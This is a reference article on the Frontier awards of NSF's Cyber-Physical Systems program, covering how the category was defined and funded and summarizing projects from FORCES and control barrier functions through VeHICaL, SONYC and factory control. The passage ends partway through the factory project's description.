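# The Frontier awards of the US National Science Foundation's Cyber-Physical Systems program

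## Why NSF created the Frontier category, and how it chose projects, 2008 to 2013

The Frontier awards were the largest research grants in the Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) program of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency that funds basic research in most fields of science and engineering. NSF introduced the category in 2012, initially calling it "Frontiers", and kept it until 2025. Each award supported a research team for four or five years. NSF accepted requests for $10 million only under the first call for proposals and cut the limit to $7 million in the second. No known award exceeded $9 million, although people often describe the awards as $10 million grants.

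### The systems and the program

A cyber-physical system is an engineered system in which computation and physical parts act on each other. Gill (2008), the NSF official who was the program's contact for computing, used a broader definition in the talk *From Vision to Reality*. It also covered biological systems whose operations are "integrated, monitored, and/or controlled by a computational core".

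In the electric power grid, for example, generators, lines and consumers follow the laws of physics, while computers read measurements from them, open and close switches, and raise or lower output. Every switching decision changes the flow of power, which changes the measurements used for the next decision. NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, the 2012 solicitation (call for proposals) that created the Frontier category, describes blackouts in which a minor event quickly escalates into the loss of power over a large region. The analysis tools of the time could not adequately predict such behavior.

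In the program's first call, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (2008), NSF had traced the difficulty to a split between disciplines. Computer science builds on discrete mathematics, which suits a switch that is either open or closed, while engineering relies mostly on continuous mathematics, which suits a voltage that drifts. Designers therefore developed the two halves of a system separately, with different tools, and left wide safety margins between them. Where price or performance ruled out such margins, designers had trouble judging how a decision would affect the whole system, so they relied on testing, which becomes unmanageable as systems grow more complex. By NSF's account, certification by then accounted for more than half of a system's total cost, and fear of side effects discouraged even small software updates.

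Through the program, NSF sought principles that hold across applications, so that engineers could use the same general science to build a dependable grid controller or a dependable pacemaker. NSF's computing and engineering directorates ran the program jointly. They also paid for the CPS Virtual Organization (CPS-VO), a website and community through which projects could share software, data and teaching material.

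### From Large projects to Frontiers

Big team grants existed in the program from the start. The 2008 call sorted projects into Small, Medium and Large, and a Large project could receive up to $1 million a year for up to five years. NSF expected several investigators, from one discipline or many, to work together on a coherent set of research issues. It already asked for an education and outreach plan and a management plan for Large projects. If several universities took part, one had to submit a single proposal and pay the others through subcontracts. The first competition had about $30 million for up to 40 awards of all sizes.

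The program then moved toward larger teams. NSF's 2011 solicitation, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (NSF 11-516), dropped the Small class, raised the maximum length of Medium projects to four years, and described Large projects as "multi-university" as well as multi-investigator. The limit for a Large project did not change.

NSF 12-520, the 2012 solicitation, replaced Medium and Large with three new project types. A Breakthrough project had to offer a significant advance in the fundamentals of the field. A Synergy project had to apply several disciplines to one clear goal. A Frontiers project had to address a critical challenge that a set of smaller projects could not meet. NSF said it meant the new descriptions to emphasize differences in research goals "rather than size of budget". It let the budget ranges of Synergy and Frontiers overlap, so a team seeking $1.5 million could choose the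 type that matched its aims.

NSF's budget priorities favored ambitious projects at the time. In early 2012, the CPS Virtual Organization (CPS-VO) posted *CPS Highlighted in NSF's FY 2013 Budget*, a letter from Farnam Jahanian, the head of NSF's computing directorate, with a note welcoming the field's new status as an agency-level priority. Jahanian's directorate was requesting $91 million, an increase of 82%, for a wider initiative that joined cyber-physical systems with robotics, manufacturing and materials. *Cyber-Enabled Materials, Manufacturing, and Smart Systems (CEMMSS)*, the chapter on that initiative in NSF's fiscal 2014 budget request, named "mid-scale team-based interdisciplinary research" as the emphasis for fiscal 2013. The Frontiers type fits that emphasis well, although the solicitation doesn't explain how program staff arrived at the type.

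### What a Frontiers proposal had to show

A Frontier team had to identify a critical problem in the science, engineering or technology of cyber-physical systems and, above all, persuade reviewers that no set of smaller grants would solve it. NSF said that the project's goal, scale and degree of integration all had to "clearly require this major investment". At their maximum budgets, five Synergy projects or thirteen Breakthrough projects could have been funded with $10 million. NSF offered no measure for comparing a Frontier project with a set of smaller ones, so teams had to argue their case, particularly by showing how tightly the parts of the project depended on one another. For example, five separate studies of parts of a power grid would not have qualified, even if each was good.

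The research plan for a Frontier project had to include a demonstration in a prototype or testbed, meaning a physical or simulated system for trying out results, and the validation plan had to include experiments on an actual cyber-physical system. The team had to plan how it would share its results and testbed with other researchers through the virtual organization, though NSF called such sharing only "highly desirable" for the smaller types of project. The team also needed a plan for putting its results into practice that involved potential users.

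Applicants also had to submit two documents of at most three pages each. The education and outreach plan had to describe teaching that crossed departmental boundaries and would have an effect beyond the participating universities. The management plan had to set out each senior researcher's role, a timeline for coordination, a way of tracking progress, and the amount set aside for administration. It also had to name one person responsible for carrying it out and provide for a kick-off meeting with NSF. Both requirements came from those for Large projects.

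Under NSF 12-520, universities could submit linked proposals for one project, with a separate grant for each university, whereas the Large class had required a single proposal with subcontracts. The total for such a collaborative award is therefore the sum of several records in NSF's database.

### The money

NSF 12-520 allowed Frontiers proposals to request $1.2 million to $10 million over four to five years. NSF expected to make at most two of these awards in a year, from a total program budget of roughly $31.5 million. Two awards of $10 million would have used 63% of that budget.

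The percentage compares the full cost of the awards with one year's budget, so it overstates the immediate strain. NSF could also make awards as continuing grants, which it pays in instalments. Two $10 million projects spread evenly over five years would have cost $4 million a year, about 13% of the budget. But if NSF had chosen two more projects of that size every year, the instalments would have reached $20 million a year by the fifth year.

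NSF soon issued a replacement for fiscal 2013, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (NSF 13-502). It lowered the limits for all three types and raised the expected annual budget slightly, to about $32 million.

| Type | Total request, NSF 12-520 | Total request, NSF 13-502 | Duration | Awards expected in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | up to $750,000 | up to $500,000 | up to 3 years | up to 10 |
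| Synergy | $750,001 to $2,000,000 | $500,001 to $1,000,000 | 3 to 4 years | about 20 |
| Frontiers | $1,200,000 to $10,000,000 | $1,000,001 to $7,000,000 | 4 to 5 years | up to 2 |

At the new ceiling, two Frontiers awards would have cost $14 million, or 44% of a year's budget. NSF gave no reason for the cut. It called the revisions to the solicitation minor and noted only that the funding ranges had changed. The sums in the table suggest that NSF wanted to bring the potential cost of the awards closer to its budget. If NSF had made all 32 awards it expected under NSF 12-520 at the maximum size, they would have cost $67.5 million, more than twice the money available. Under NSF 13-502, the same 32 awards would have cost $39 million, which was still over budget but much closer. Funding had also not grown as hoped. Fiscal 2013 opened under a stopgap budget that held the computing directorate's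 share at $50.5 million, far below the $91 million it had requested, according to figures in NSF's chapter on the wider initiative.

The $10 million ceiling seems to have applied to only one round of applications. NSF 12-520 listed three submission windows, the first from 15 February to 15 March 2012 and the second opening on 17 December. NSF had replaced the text of *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* by 6 October 2012, when a web archive at the University of North Texas captured the new version, before the second window was due to open. The $9 million award to the FORCES project would have exceeded the new limit, so its team presumably applied in the first round.

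The lower limits also removed the overlap between Synergy and Frontiers. NSF kept its language about goals, but any team that wanted more than $1 million now had to submit a Frontiers proposal, so budget size again determined the category. A $1.5 million project that could have competed for one of about twenty Synergy awards in 2012 had to compete for one of two Frontiers awards in 2013, against teams asking for several times as much. Its proposal also had to argue that smaller projects could not do the same work.

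### The other Frontier awards

NSF also used the name "Frontier" in its cybersecurity program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, which probably accounts for some of the confusion about size. That program had Small, Medium and Frontier classes, and its Frontier awards did reach $10 million in 2013. Its purpose was to protect computer systems and networks from attack, whether or not they controlled anything physical. It had its own solicitation and submission dates. Cybersecurity teams could submit Frontier proposals from 4 to 19 November 2013, while the CPS program took proposals of all types in the second half of January. Readers can usually tell the two programs' Frontier grants from these years apart by title, because NSF required applicants to the CPS program to begin theirs with "CPS: Frontiers".

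### How NSF judged the proposals

NSF reviewed Frontiers proposals through its ordinary process, with some additions. Only US universities, colleges and non-profit research organizations could apply, but companies could join as subcontractors or unpaid partners. No one could be a senior team member on more than two proposals a year. If someone was listed on more, NSF kept the first two it received and returned the rest unread.

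A program officer, the NSF scientist or engineer in charge of the review, read each proposal and chose outside experts to review it, usually three to ten. Applicants could suggest reviewers or ask NSF to avoid certain people, but the officer decided. The experts sent in written reviews individually, met as a panel, or did both. Each expert gave a rating with a written explanation and recommended that NSF support or decline the proposal.

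NSF did not have to follow the reviewers' advice. The program officer weighed it with other considerations, such as the program's needs, and made a recommendation to the division director, who made the scientific decision. NSF aimed to make that decision within six months of the deadline. A separate office then examined the budget and business terms, and only a grants officer there could commit money. Applicants received the full text of their reviews, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of the outcome. In the second solicitation, NSF added that program officers might also gather comments from site visits before making a recommendation, which makes more sense for a $7 million project than for a $500,000 one.

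NSF did not promise a panel in either solicitation, but it did convene panels for the program. According to the CPS Virtual Organization's page for a February 2014 workshop, the event was meant to teach newer applicants what NSF, "and importantly, the panels convened by NSF", expected of a successful proposal. The speakers were NSF program directors and researchers who already held CPS grants.

Reviewers applied two criteria that NSF uses for all its grants. Intellectual merit is the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts are the potential benefits to society, such as better teaching or a stronger economy. In the 2013 solicitation, NSF described each criterion as necessary but not sufficient on its own. For both, reviewers considered the originality of the idea, the soundness of the plan, the team's qualifications and its resources. Because the CPS program was looking for general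 principles, it added a criterion that a proposal should take an integrated approach that would work in more than one field of application, so a Frontiers proposal useful only for pacemakers would have scored poorly on it.

For Frontiers alone, reviewers also judged the strength of the education and outreach plan and the management plan. Neither solicitation lists the category's defining test, that smaller projects would fail, among its review criteria. The test entered the review indirectly, because every applicant had to explain in the proposal how the research fitted the description of its project type. NSF keeps reviews confidential, so it is impossible to know how much weight reviewers gave it.

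NSF does not appear to have published the number of Frontiers proposals it received, so no one outside the agency can work out a success rate. The solicitations give only the number of awards expected. *Cyber-Enabled Materials, Manufacturing, and Smart Systems (CEMMSS)*, a chapter of NSF's fiscal 2015 budget request, lists two "Frontier" projects and ten Breakthrough projects among the fiscal 2013 awards, within a total CPS investment of just over $31 million, but not the number of teams that applied. NSF also planned a workshop for researchers who had applied unsuccessfully for CPS funding. NSF's *Report to the National Science Board* (2013) covers success rates across the foundation, which funded about 11,000 of 55,000 proposals a year, according to the 2013 solicitation. That overall rate of 20% is a poor guide to the Frontiers rate, because with two awards, ten proposals would have meant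 a 20% success rate and forty would have meant 5%.

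## The first awards, 2013 to 2015: resilient infrastructure, control software, clocks and medical devices

In 2013, the National Science Foundation announced the program's first two Frontier awards. It gave $9 million to FORCES, a project on infrastructure that can withstand attacks and failures, and $4 million to a project on control software for cars and robots. By 2015 it had added three projects, on clocks, heart devices and living cells. The four awards other than FORCES averaged about $4.2 million, less than half the FORCES award and well below the reduced ceiling of $7 million.

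### FORCES: joining control and incentives

S. Shankar Sastry, dean of engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, led FORCES (Foundations of Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems), with teams at MIT, Vanderbilt University and the University of Michigan. MIT News identified Saurabh Amin of MIT as the project's chief scientist. The Vanderbilt team was building a software framework to connect design tools, and also worked on assessing threats and diagnosing faults, according to the university's *$9M NSF grant to help Vanderbilt engineers expand frontier of cyber-physical systems*.

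Sources disagree about the project's length. Vanderbilt's copy of NSF's announcement has "five-year", but Lab Manager's copy, *National Science Foundation Announces Projects to Expand the Frontiers of Cyber-Physical Systems*, has "four-year". The grant records support five years. Teneketzis (2015), in Michigan's record of *Foundations of Resilient CybEr-Physical Systems (FORCES)*, gave the dates as April 2013 to March 2018, and CPS-VO lists the same period for Vanderbilt. Berkeley's $3.6 million grant lasted longer, presumably because NSF extended it. Sastry (2015) gave its end date as March 2020 in a record with the same title, but Grantome, a website that copies federal grant records, lists March 2022.

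The project combined resilient control with economic incentives. Resilient control uses algorithms to keep a system working despite faults and intrusions. Economic incentives are payments, prices or penalties that give people and companies a reason to protect the system. Engineers had treated these as separate subjects, which suited older control systems. The team argued in CPS-VO's *Foundations of Resilient CybEr-Physical Systems (FORCES)* that the separation no longer worked, because newer systems ran faster, covered more connected territory, mixed more kinds of equipment and involved more interaction between people and machines.

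Suppose, for example, that a power utility could spend $1 million on protection that would save it $600,000 in damage and save a neighboring utility $800,000. The two together would gain, but the first utility would lose $400,000, so it would probably decline. Better control algorithms don't help if no one pays to install them. Incentives can also fail without suitable control. If a price signal makes thousands of air conditioners switch off at once, the grid's controller has to handle the sudden drop in demand. Sastry described the result as a gap between the level of resilience that individuals choose and the level that is best for society, and attributed it to incomplete and unequal information. For instance, an operator knows its own weaknesses better than a regulator does.

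The team chose electricity and transportation as its test areas. Some of its work dealt with attackers. *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions* (2015), which credits all four FORCES grants, is about sending flow through a network when an adversary may cut its links. Other work dealt with incentives for ordinary electricity users.

### Paying households to use less power

*Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* (Zhou, Balandat and colleagues, 2017) studies companies that pay households to cut their electricity use for an hour when supply is short. These companies sell the combined reduction on the wholesale market, so they want to recruit the households that will cut the most for the least money. Only the households know how much payment they would need, and they have a reason to exaggerate. The paper credits Berkeley's FORCES grant and a grant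 from the California Energy Commission.

The proposed solution is a kind of auction. A household that joins earns a reward for each unit it uses below a baseline and pays a penalty for each unit above it. The company uses what each household reports about its habits and sensitivity to price to calculate a threshold, the lowest reward at which the household can expect not to lose money. It recruits households in order of threshold, starting with the lowest, until the expected reductions meet its target. It then sets each recruit's reward at the threshold of the last household it would have needed without that recruit.

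The paper's small example has six households, with thresholds of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1, and a target of 4.3 units. At a reward of 1.0, the first two households would cut 4.5 units, so the company recruits both. If either were missing, the company would have to raise the reward to 1.8, the fourth household's threshold, to meet the target, so it pays both 1.8 per unit. A household's report affects whether it is recruited but not its pay. Overstating its threshold may lose it a profitable deal and understating it may leave it with an unprofitable one, so a household does best to report honestly, whatever the others do.

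Getting households to report their thresholds honestly costs the company money. If it already knew every threshold, it could pay each household exactly that amount. In the example, it would recruit three households instead of two and pay about 5.5 in total instead of 10.3. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference when they simulated 500 households using hourly meter readings from 1,000 California customers. A company that knew every threshold did about 45% better.

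The simulation also showed that California's way of measuring reductions could credit households for cuts they hadn't made. The baseline for a weekday hour was the household's average use in that hour over the ten most recent business days. A household with a baseline of 1.5 kilowatt-hours that would have used only 1.2 anyway would get credit for a cut of 0.3. When the company's target was small, these "virtual reductions" made up almost the whole measured total, because households with inflated baselines needed the least reward and the auction picked them first. Averaging over more days reduced the problem.

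Zhou and colleagues used real meter readings but had to assume how strongly households respond to rewards. In their simulation, a household offered nothing cuts nothing, and larger rewards bring larger cuts. A later experiment gives reason to doubt this assumption. In *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Residential Demand Response*, Zhou, Balandat and Tomlin (2017) analyzed a randomized trial with about 7,000 California households, in which the company OhmConnect offered between $0.05 and $3.00 per kilowatt-hour saved. Households cut their use by about 0.10 kilowatt-hours, or 11%, each time, but the size of the reward mattered little. Each additional dollar added only about 0.013 kilowatt-hours to the cut, though the researchers advised caution about that estimate because one reward level gave odd results.

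Automation seems to have mattered more. Households with an active smart-home device cut their use by 37%, compared with 10% for the rest, although the households that installed devices may have differed in other ways. If these results hold generally, an auction that finds price-sensitive households would benefit a company less than the simulation suggests. The trial was not a FORCES product, at least formally. Its paper lists the California Energy Commission as the funder and does not credit the NSF award.

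### Correct-by-Design: control software with guarantees

Jessy Grizzle of the University of Michigan led the other 2013 project, *Correct-by-Design Control Software Synthesis for Highly Dynamic Systems*, with teams at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Texas A&M and Carnegie Mellon. It dealt with machines for which a delay of a few milliseconds can be disastrous, such as a car losing its grip in a fast corner, a drone landing, or a two-legged robot moving quickly through rubble. Engineers designed the software for such machines through experience, long testing and fine adjustment. The team noted in CPS-VO's *Correct-by-Design Control Software Synthesis for Highly Dynamic Systems* that the finished system came with no formal guarantee that it met its specification. To provide that guarantee, the team wanted to derive the controller mathematically from the specification.

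The Correct-by-Design award was worth $4 million, according to NSF's announcement, which gives $13 million for the two 2013 projects together. MIT News reported $14 million for the pair, which would imply $5 million for Correct-by-Design, but it gave no figure for that project. *Bipedal Robotics Researcher Supports Multi-University Effort to Advance Cyber-Physical Systems*, a Texas A&M statement published by RoboticsTomorrow, also gives $4 million, including $1.1 million for the work of Aaron Ames, then at that university. Grantome lists $306,000 for Carnegie Mellon, which leaves about $2.6 million for Michigan and UCLA.

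Ames moved to Georgia Tech, and CPS-VO lists a separate grant there from July 2015 to March 2017. The Texas A&M record on CPS-VO describes that grant as a continuation, so adding both grants in full would probably count some money twice. NSF announced a four-year project, and Carnegie Mellon's grant ended after four years, in March 2017, but Michigan's ran until March 2018. Grantome lists the grants from both 2013 projects under fiscal 2012, which fits the view that the teams applied under the first call.

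### Control barrier functions

One result of the project was a method for combining safety with performance. Ames, Xu and colleagues presented it in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), which acknowledged the project's grants to Texas A&M, Michigan and UCLA. They built on control barrier functions, which other researchers had proposed in 2007.

A barrier function, h, turns the state of a machine into a single number that is zero or positive when the machine is safe and negative when it is not. The controller then has to obey a rule about how fast h may fall:

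rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When h is large, the machine is far from danger and h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as h does and reaches zero at h = 0, so a machine that starts in a safe state and always obeys the rule stays safe.

Cruise control that adapts to the car ahead is a good example. Ames and colleagues used a rule of thumb for drivers that amounts to staying at least 1.8 seconds behind:

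h = gap − 1.8 × own speed

Suppose a car is traveling at 25 meters per second (90 km/h), 54 meters behind another car that holds a steady 20 meters per second. The required gap is 45 meters, so h = 9. The gap is closing at 5 meters per second. If the car brakes at b meters per second squared, its required gap shrinks by 1.8b meters every second, so h changes at a rate of −5 + 1.8b. With γ = 0.5, the rule becomes:

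−5 + 1.8b ≥ −4.5

The car must brake at 0.28 m/s² or more, which is very gentle.

Earlier versions of the method did not allow h to fall at all, even well inside the safe region. In the same situation, the car would have had to brake at 2.78 m/s², ten times as hard, despite having 9 meters to spare. The looser rule leaves the controller more freedom to meet other goals. Ames and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a barrier function of this kind exists for any set of states that the system never leaves.

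The controller uses that freedom by solving a small optimization problem, called a quadratic program, many times a second to find the wheel force that best maintains the driver's chosen speed without breaking the safety rule. It can give up that speed for as long as necessary, but it must always obey the safety rule. It therefore follows a slower car at a safe distance and speeds up again when the road clears.

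### When the brakes cannot deliver

The guarantee fails if the rule requires more braking than the car can produce or the designer allows. Ames and colleagues limited braking to a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, about 2.45 m/s², for passenger comfort. If the two cars travel at the same speeds as before but the gap is only 45.5 meters, h is 0.5 and the rule requires 2.64 m/s². No permitted force satisfies it, so the optimization problem has no solution. If the car ahead then starts braking as hard as the limit allows, h keeps falling by about 0.6 meters per second even when the following car brakes equally hard, and it becomes negative within a second. The cars would not have collided at that point, but the gap would be below the 1.8-second limit.

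A stricter barrier function fixes this by accounting for the braking limit in advance. It adds to the required gap the distance the car could lose if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. If both cars can brake at up to 2.45 m/s², the formula in the paper raises the required gap in this example from 45 meters to 49.8. A gap of 54 meters is still safe, but 45.5 is not, so a car that followed the stricter rule from the start would have braked earlier and never reached that position.

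Ames and colleagues tested both versions in a simulation. A 1,650-kilogram car started at 18 meters per second, with a target speed of 22, and was 150 meters behind a car moving at 10. With the simple barrier, the car kept its distance but exceeded the comfort limits on acceleration and braking. With the stricter barrier, it stayed within every limit, though it braked sooner and took longer to reach its target speed. In a second simulation, on a curved road, a similar controller kept a car within 0.9 meters of the center of its lane. The team had also run the cruise controllers in real time on scale-model cars.

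These proofs apply to a mathematical model. In the cruise-control model, the cars are points moving in a straight line and the brakes respond without delay. Finding a suitable barrier function is also hard. Ames and colleagues worked out the stricter barriers specially for cruise control and lane keeping, and left a general method as an open problem. That problem remains at least partly open. AI Analytics' *Parametric Control Barrier Functions For Complex Modern Safety-Critical Applications*, which reproduces the record of a more recent NSF grant to Michigan, says that systematic design procedures exist only for specific classes of systems and constraints.

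### ROSELINE: agreeing on the time

In 2014, NSF made a five-year, $4 million Frontier award to ROSELINE, according to UC San Diego's *Keeping Track of Time in Cyber-Physical Systems*. The project aimed to give many devices a shared and precise knowledge of the time, which they need to locate things, take turns communicating and act together. For example, if the clocks of two roadside sensors differ by a hundredth of a second, the sensors will disagree by 25 centimeters about the position of a car traveling at 25 meters per second. Radio positioning is far more sensitive to clock errors, because a radio signal travels about 300 meters in a millionth of a second.

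Even with a good clock, delays and errors can enter at every step between the clock and the program that uses it. According to CPS-VO's *NSF Frontiers Projects*, the ROSELINE team therefore planned to work on the clocks themselves, the protocols that synchronize them, operating systems, and the algorithms for sensing and control. The team also wanted timekeeping to be secure, because an attacker who can shift a device's clock can mislead a controller without altering its other measurements.

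### CyberHeart and BioCPS

NSF made two more Frontier awards in 2015, worth $8.75 million together, and both took the program into biology.

Scott Smolka of Stony Brook University led CyberHeart, a collaborative project on medical devices such as pacemakers. A pacemaker and a heart form a loop, much as a cruise controller and a car do. The device senses the heartbeat and sends electrical pulses, which change the heartbeat it senses next. Testing the device alone therefore leaves out the heart's response, which differs from patient to patient. The CyberHeart team set out to build a platform that combined virtual hearts, each modeled on an individual patient, with models of the treatment a device delivers. Developers could then try a design on many virtual hearts before any patient received it. The project's formal title, *Compositional, Approximate, and Quantitative Reasoning for Medical Cyber-Physical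 Systems*, points to mathematical analysis as well as simulation. As with the car-following proofs, any conclusion about safety would depend on how well the model matched the real system, which is harder to establish for a heart than for a car. NSF later limited medical proposals to the program.

*BioCPS for Engineering Living Cells* was the more unusual choice. It aimed to make populations of cells arrange themselves into patterns that a designer had chosen. The team planned to work with the bacterium *E. coli*, hamster ovary cells, and human stem cells made by reprogramming adult cells. It intended to combine synthetic biology, in which researchers give cells new genetic instructions, with mobile robots measured in thousandths of a millimeter. The project fits Gill's definition of a cyber-physical system, which included biology. Its control problem differed from those of the other four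 projects because cells grow, divide and vary, so a designer can't specify each cell's behavior as an engineer can specify a brake's.

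## Later awards, from 2016: semi-autonomous vehicles, city noise, factories and computing limits

From 2016 to 2022, NSF made at least six more Frontier awards. Together they were worth about $31.5 million, part of which came from the US Department of Agriculture. The three projects that began in 2016 averaged about $4.4 million, and the three later ones about $6.1 million. None exceeded the $7 million ceiling that NSF had set for 2013.

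| Project | Led from | Total | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeHICaL | University of California, Berkeley | $4.6 million | September 2016 to August 2023 |
| SONYC | New York University | $4.6 million | August 2016 to July 2021 |
| Software Defined Control | University of Michigan | about $4 million | five years from 2016 |
| Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS | University of New Mexico and Purdue University | $5.5 million | 2019 to 2025 |
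| COALESCE | Iowa State University | $7 million | April 2021 to March 2026 |
| Computation-Aware Algorithmic Design | University of California, Santa Cruz | $5.8 million | July 2022 to June 2027 |

The figure for Software Defined Control is an estimate. NSF (2016) announced a combined total of more than $13 million for the first three awards, and the other two projects account for $9.2 million of it.

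### VeHICaL: sharing control with a person

Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley led VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems), with researchers at Caltech and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The award was $4.6 million over five years, according to TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016). Grantome lists $3.59 million of that for Berkeley, which leaves about $1 million for the other two universities.

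The project dealt with machines that a computer and a person control together, such as cars with driver assistance and drones with a remote operator. *VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) described such a machine as having an autonomous controller, a human operator and a "mixed-initiative supervisor" between them. The team wanted provable guarantees for the whole system, which required a model of the person as well as the machine.

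Suppose a car traveling at 25 meters per second is approaching roadworks it can't handle, so the driver has to take over. If the driver needs 4 seconds to respond, the car must alert them at least 100 meters before the roadworks. If the driver needs 8 seconds, the distance must be at least 200 meters. Engineers can't determine which figure is right by analyzing the car's software, because it depends on the driver.

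The answer also depends on the interface. If a clearer alert cut the driver's response time from 8 seconds to 5, the car could safely keep control for another 75 meters. Engineers who finish the controller before choosing the alert can't take advantage of this. The VeHICaL team therefore proposed designing the controller and interface together to meet requirements for the whole system, including rules for when control should pass between person and machine.

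### Finding out whether a driver is paying attention

One of the team's methods lets a self-driving car learn about another driver by provoking a reaction. *VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that edges toward a neighboring lane. A driver in that lane is likely to respond only if they are paying attention.

The car keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. Suppose it starts at 50% for each, and that an attentive driver would brake 80% of the time and a distracted one 10% of the time. If the other car brakes, the probability that its driver is attentive rises to 89%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 18%. If the first car had stayed in its lane, it would have gained no information, because both kinds of driver would have carried on as before.

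The car chooses its actions by adding two quantities:

value of an action = expected reduction in uncertainty + λ × progress toward the goal

Uncertainty here is entropy, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. In the example, nudging removes about 0.4 bits on average. The designer sets λ, and the smaller it is, the more the car probes instead of simply continuing its journey.

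Dorsa Sadigh, Seshia and two colleagues published the method in 2016, so most of the work probably preceded the award. They tested it in simulation and in a user study, and found that probing drivers gave better estimates than passive observation. But the estimates depend on assumptions about how drivers react, so a driver who sees the nudge and refuses to yield will look distracted.

Researchers on the project later tried to guard against such errors. To predict where a pedestrian will walk, they assumed that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals, with probability proportional to e^(βQ). Q measures how well an action serves the presumed goal, and β is the robot's confidence in its model. Suppose a pedestrian can turn left or right, and Q is 2 points higher for left. With β = 2, the predicted probability of a left turn is 98%. With β = 0.1, it is only 55%, so the robot has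 to leave room on both sides. The robot lowers β when the person stops behaving as predicted. The team tested its system for several robots and several people on hardware and in larger simulations.

In another study, the robots' movements served as the interface. A person supervising several robots has to judge whether each one has noticed the obstacle ahead. A robot can safely wait until the last moment to swerve, but this worries the supervisor, who may step in needlessly. The researchers estimated how much clearance each supervisor considered safe and had the robots turn away at that distance instead. Supervisors then raised fewer false alarms. Designing the controller and interface together had improved communication without adding a display or a warning sound.

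### Scenic and VerifAI: searching for failures

The Correct-by-Design team had derived its controllers from mathematical specifications. That approach doesn't extend easily to a neural network that recognizes cars in camera images, because no one can specify in terms of pixels what a car looks like. The VeHICaL team instead specified how the whole vehicle should behave and searched for situations in which it didn't behave that way. The team built two open-source tools for this, Scenic and VerifAI, which Seshia and colleagues list among the project's results.

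Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes. A Scenic program fixes some features of a scene and sets probabilities for others. For example, it might put a broken-down car in the road with traffic cones behind it, but leave the car's model, color and exact angle to chance. Each run produces a different scene that fits the description. The team rendered scenes like these as images in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, including rare ones in which one car partly hides another. The team reported that training a neural network on such images significantly improved its performance.

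VerifAI turns the description into a search. It takes a Scenic program, a simulator and a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time, such as "the car never hits a cone". It then repeats four steps:

1. It chooses values for the features that the Scenic program left open.
2. It runs the simulator with those values.
3. It checks the run against the requirement.
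4. It uses the result to choose the next values, and saves any failure for analysis.

The search works on meaningful features, such as the position of a cone, instead of individual pixels. This leaves far fewer possibilities to search and makes the failures easier to explain.

In the team's case study, a self-driving car had to change lanes to avoid a broken-down car and its cones. It stayed in its lane until the distance to the obstacle fell below 15 (presumably meters). Suppose the lane change takes 12 meters. The car has 3 meters to spare, but if its vision system overestimates the distance by 4 meters, the car starts too late and hits the cones. VerifAI looks for scenes that cause such an error. Engineers can then retrain the vision system on similar scenes, or make the car change lanes earlier.

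Such a search can prove that a system is unsafe by finding a failure, but it can't prove that a system is safe. A simulated failure may also not occur on a real road. The team was working with the American Automobile Association (AAA) and the electronics company LG on scenarios for GoMentum, a test facility for self-driving cars, which could help check whether simulated failures occur in practice. In a later summary of *VeHICaL*, Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues reported that both tools had been through industrial case studies and worked with commercial simulators.

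### Cognitive Autonomy: adapting to skill

In 2019, NSF made another award for shared control, *Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS: Turning Novices into Experts*. The award was $5.5 million over five years, according to the Oden Institute's *$5.5 million NSF Project with Topcu's Group* (2019). The University of New Mexico and Purdue co-led the project, with the University of Colorado and the University of Texas at Austin as partners, according to Purdue University's *Pitts & team awarded $5.5M for human-machine interaction research by NSF*. Pennsylvania State University later became a partner.

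VeHICaL's car had to detect whether its driver was paying attention. The Cognitive Autonomy team wanted machines to estimate a person's skill so that they could give beginners more help than experts. People learn more slowly when they are bored by too much help or frustrated by too little.

The team inferred skill through inverse optimal control. Ordinary optimal control starts with an objective, such as landing a drone gently without wasting energy, and calculates the best way to fly. The inverse method starts with a recorded flight and calculates which objective best explains it. A novice's flight implies a different objective from an expert's, even if both think they are doing the same thing. The project's website, *Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS*, describes several user studies of control schemes that adjust their assistance to the pilot's estimated skill. Some also took account of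 the pilot's self-confidence and physiological measurements. People used a joystick to land a drone on a pad in a purpose-built simulator. In a separate laboratory with real drones, one person could direct up to four at once by gesture, speech, joystick or screen.

### SONYC and Software Defined Control: watching a city and a factory

The other two awards of 2016 went to projects that use many sensors to monitor a large system. Juan Pablo Bello of New York University led SONYC (Sounds of New York City), which aimed to monitor, analyze and reduce noise. According to the project, its award was $4.6 million and its approach combined sensors, machine learning and reports from residents.

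SONYC used machine learning to identify sources of noise, so that the city could map noise by type as well as by loudness. A simple sound meter might register 85 decibels without showing whether the source was a jackhammer, a siren or a passing truck, and a city can act against a builder working at night but not against an ambulance. CPS-VO's *SONYC* lists the city's environmental and health departments, a Lower Manhattan business group and the acoustics firm Arup among the project's partners. They mattered to the design because the system had no machinery for reducing noise and relied on officials or businesses to act on what it found.

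Dawn Tilbury of the University of Michigan led Software Defined Control, a project on factories. A factory's machines usually have their own controllers, each with information about only its own part of the work. The team wanted a single up-to-date model of the whole factory. According to CPS-VO's *CPS Frontier Projects*, the model would include the machines, robots, parts, controllers and networks, and the radio tags that track the parts.

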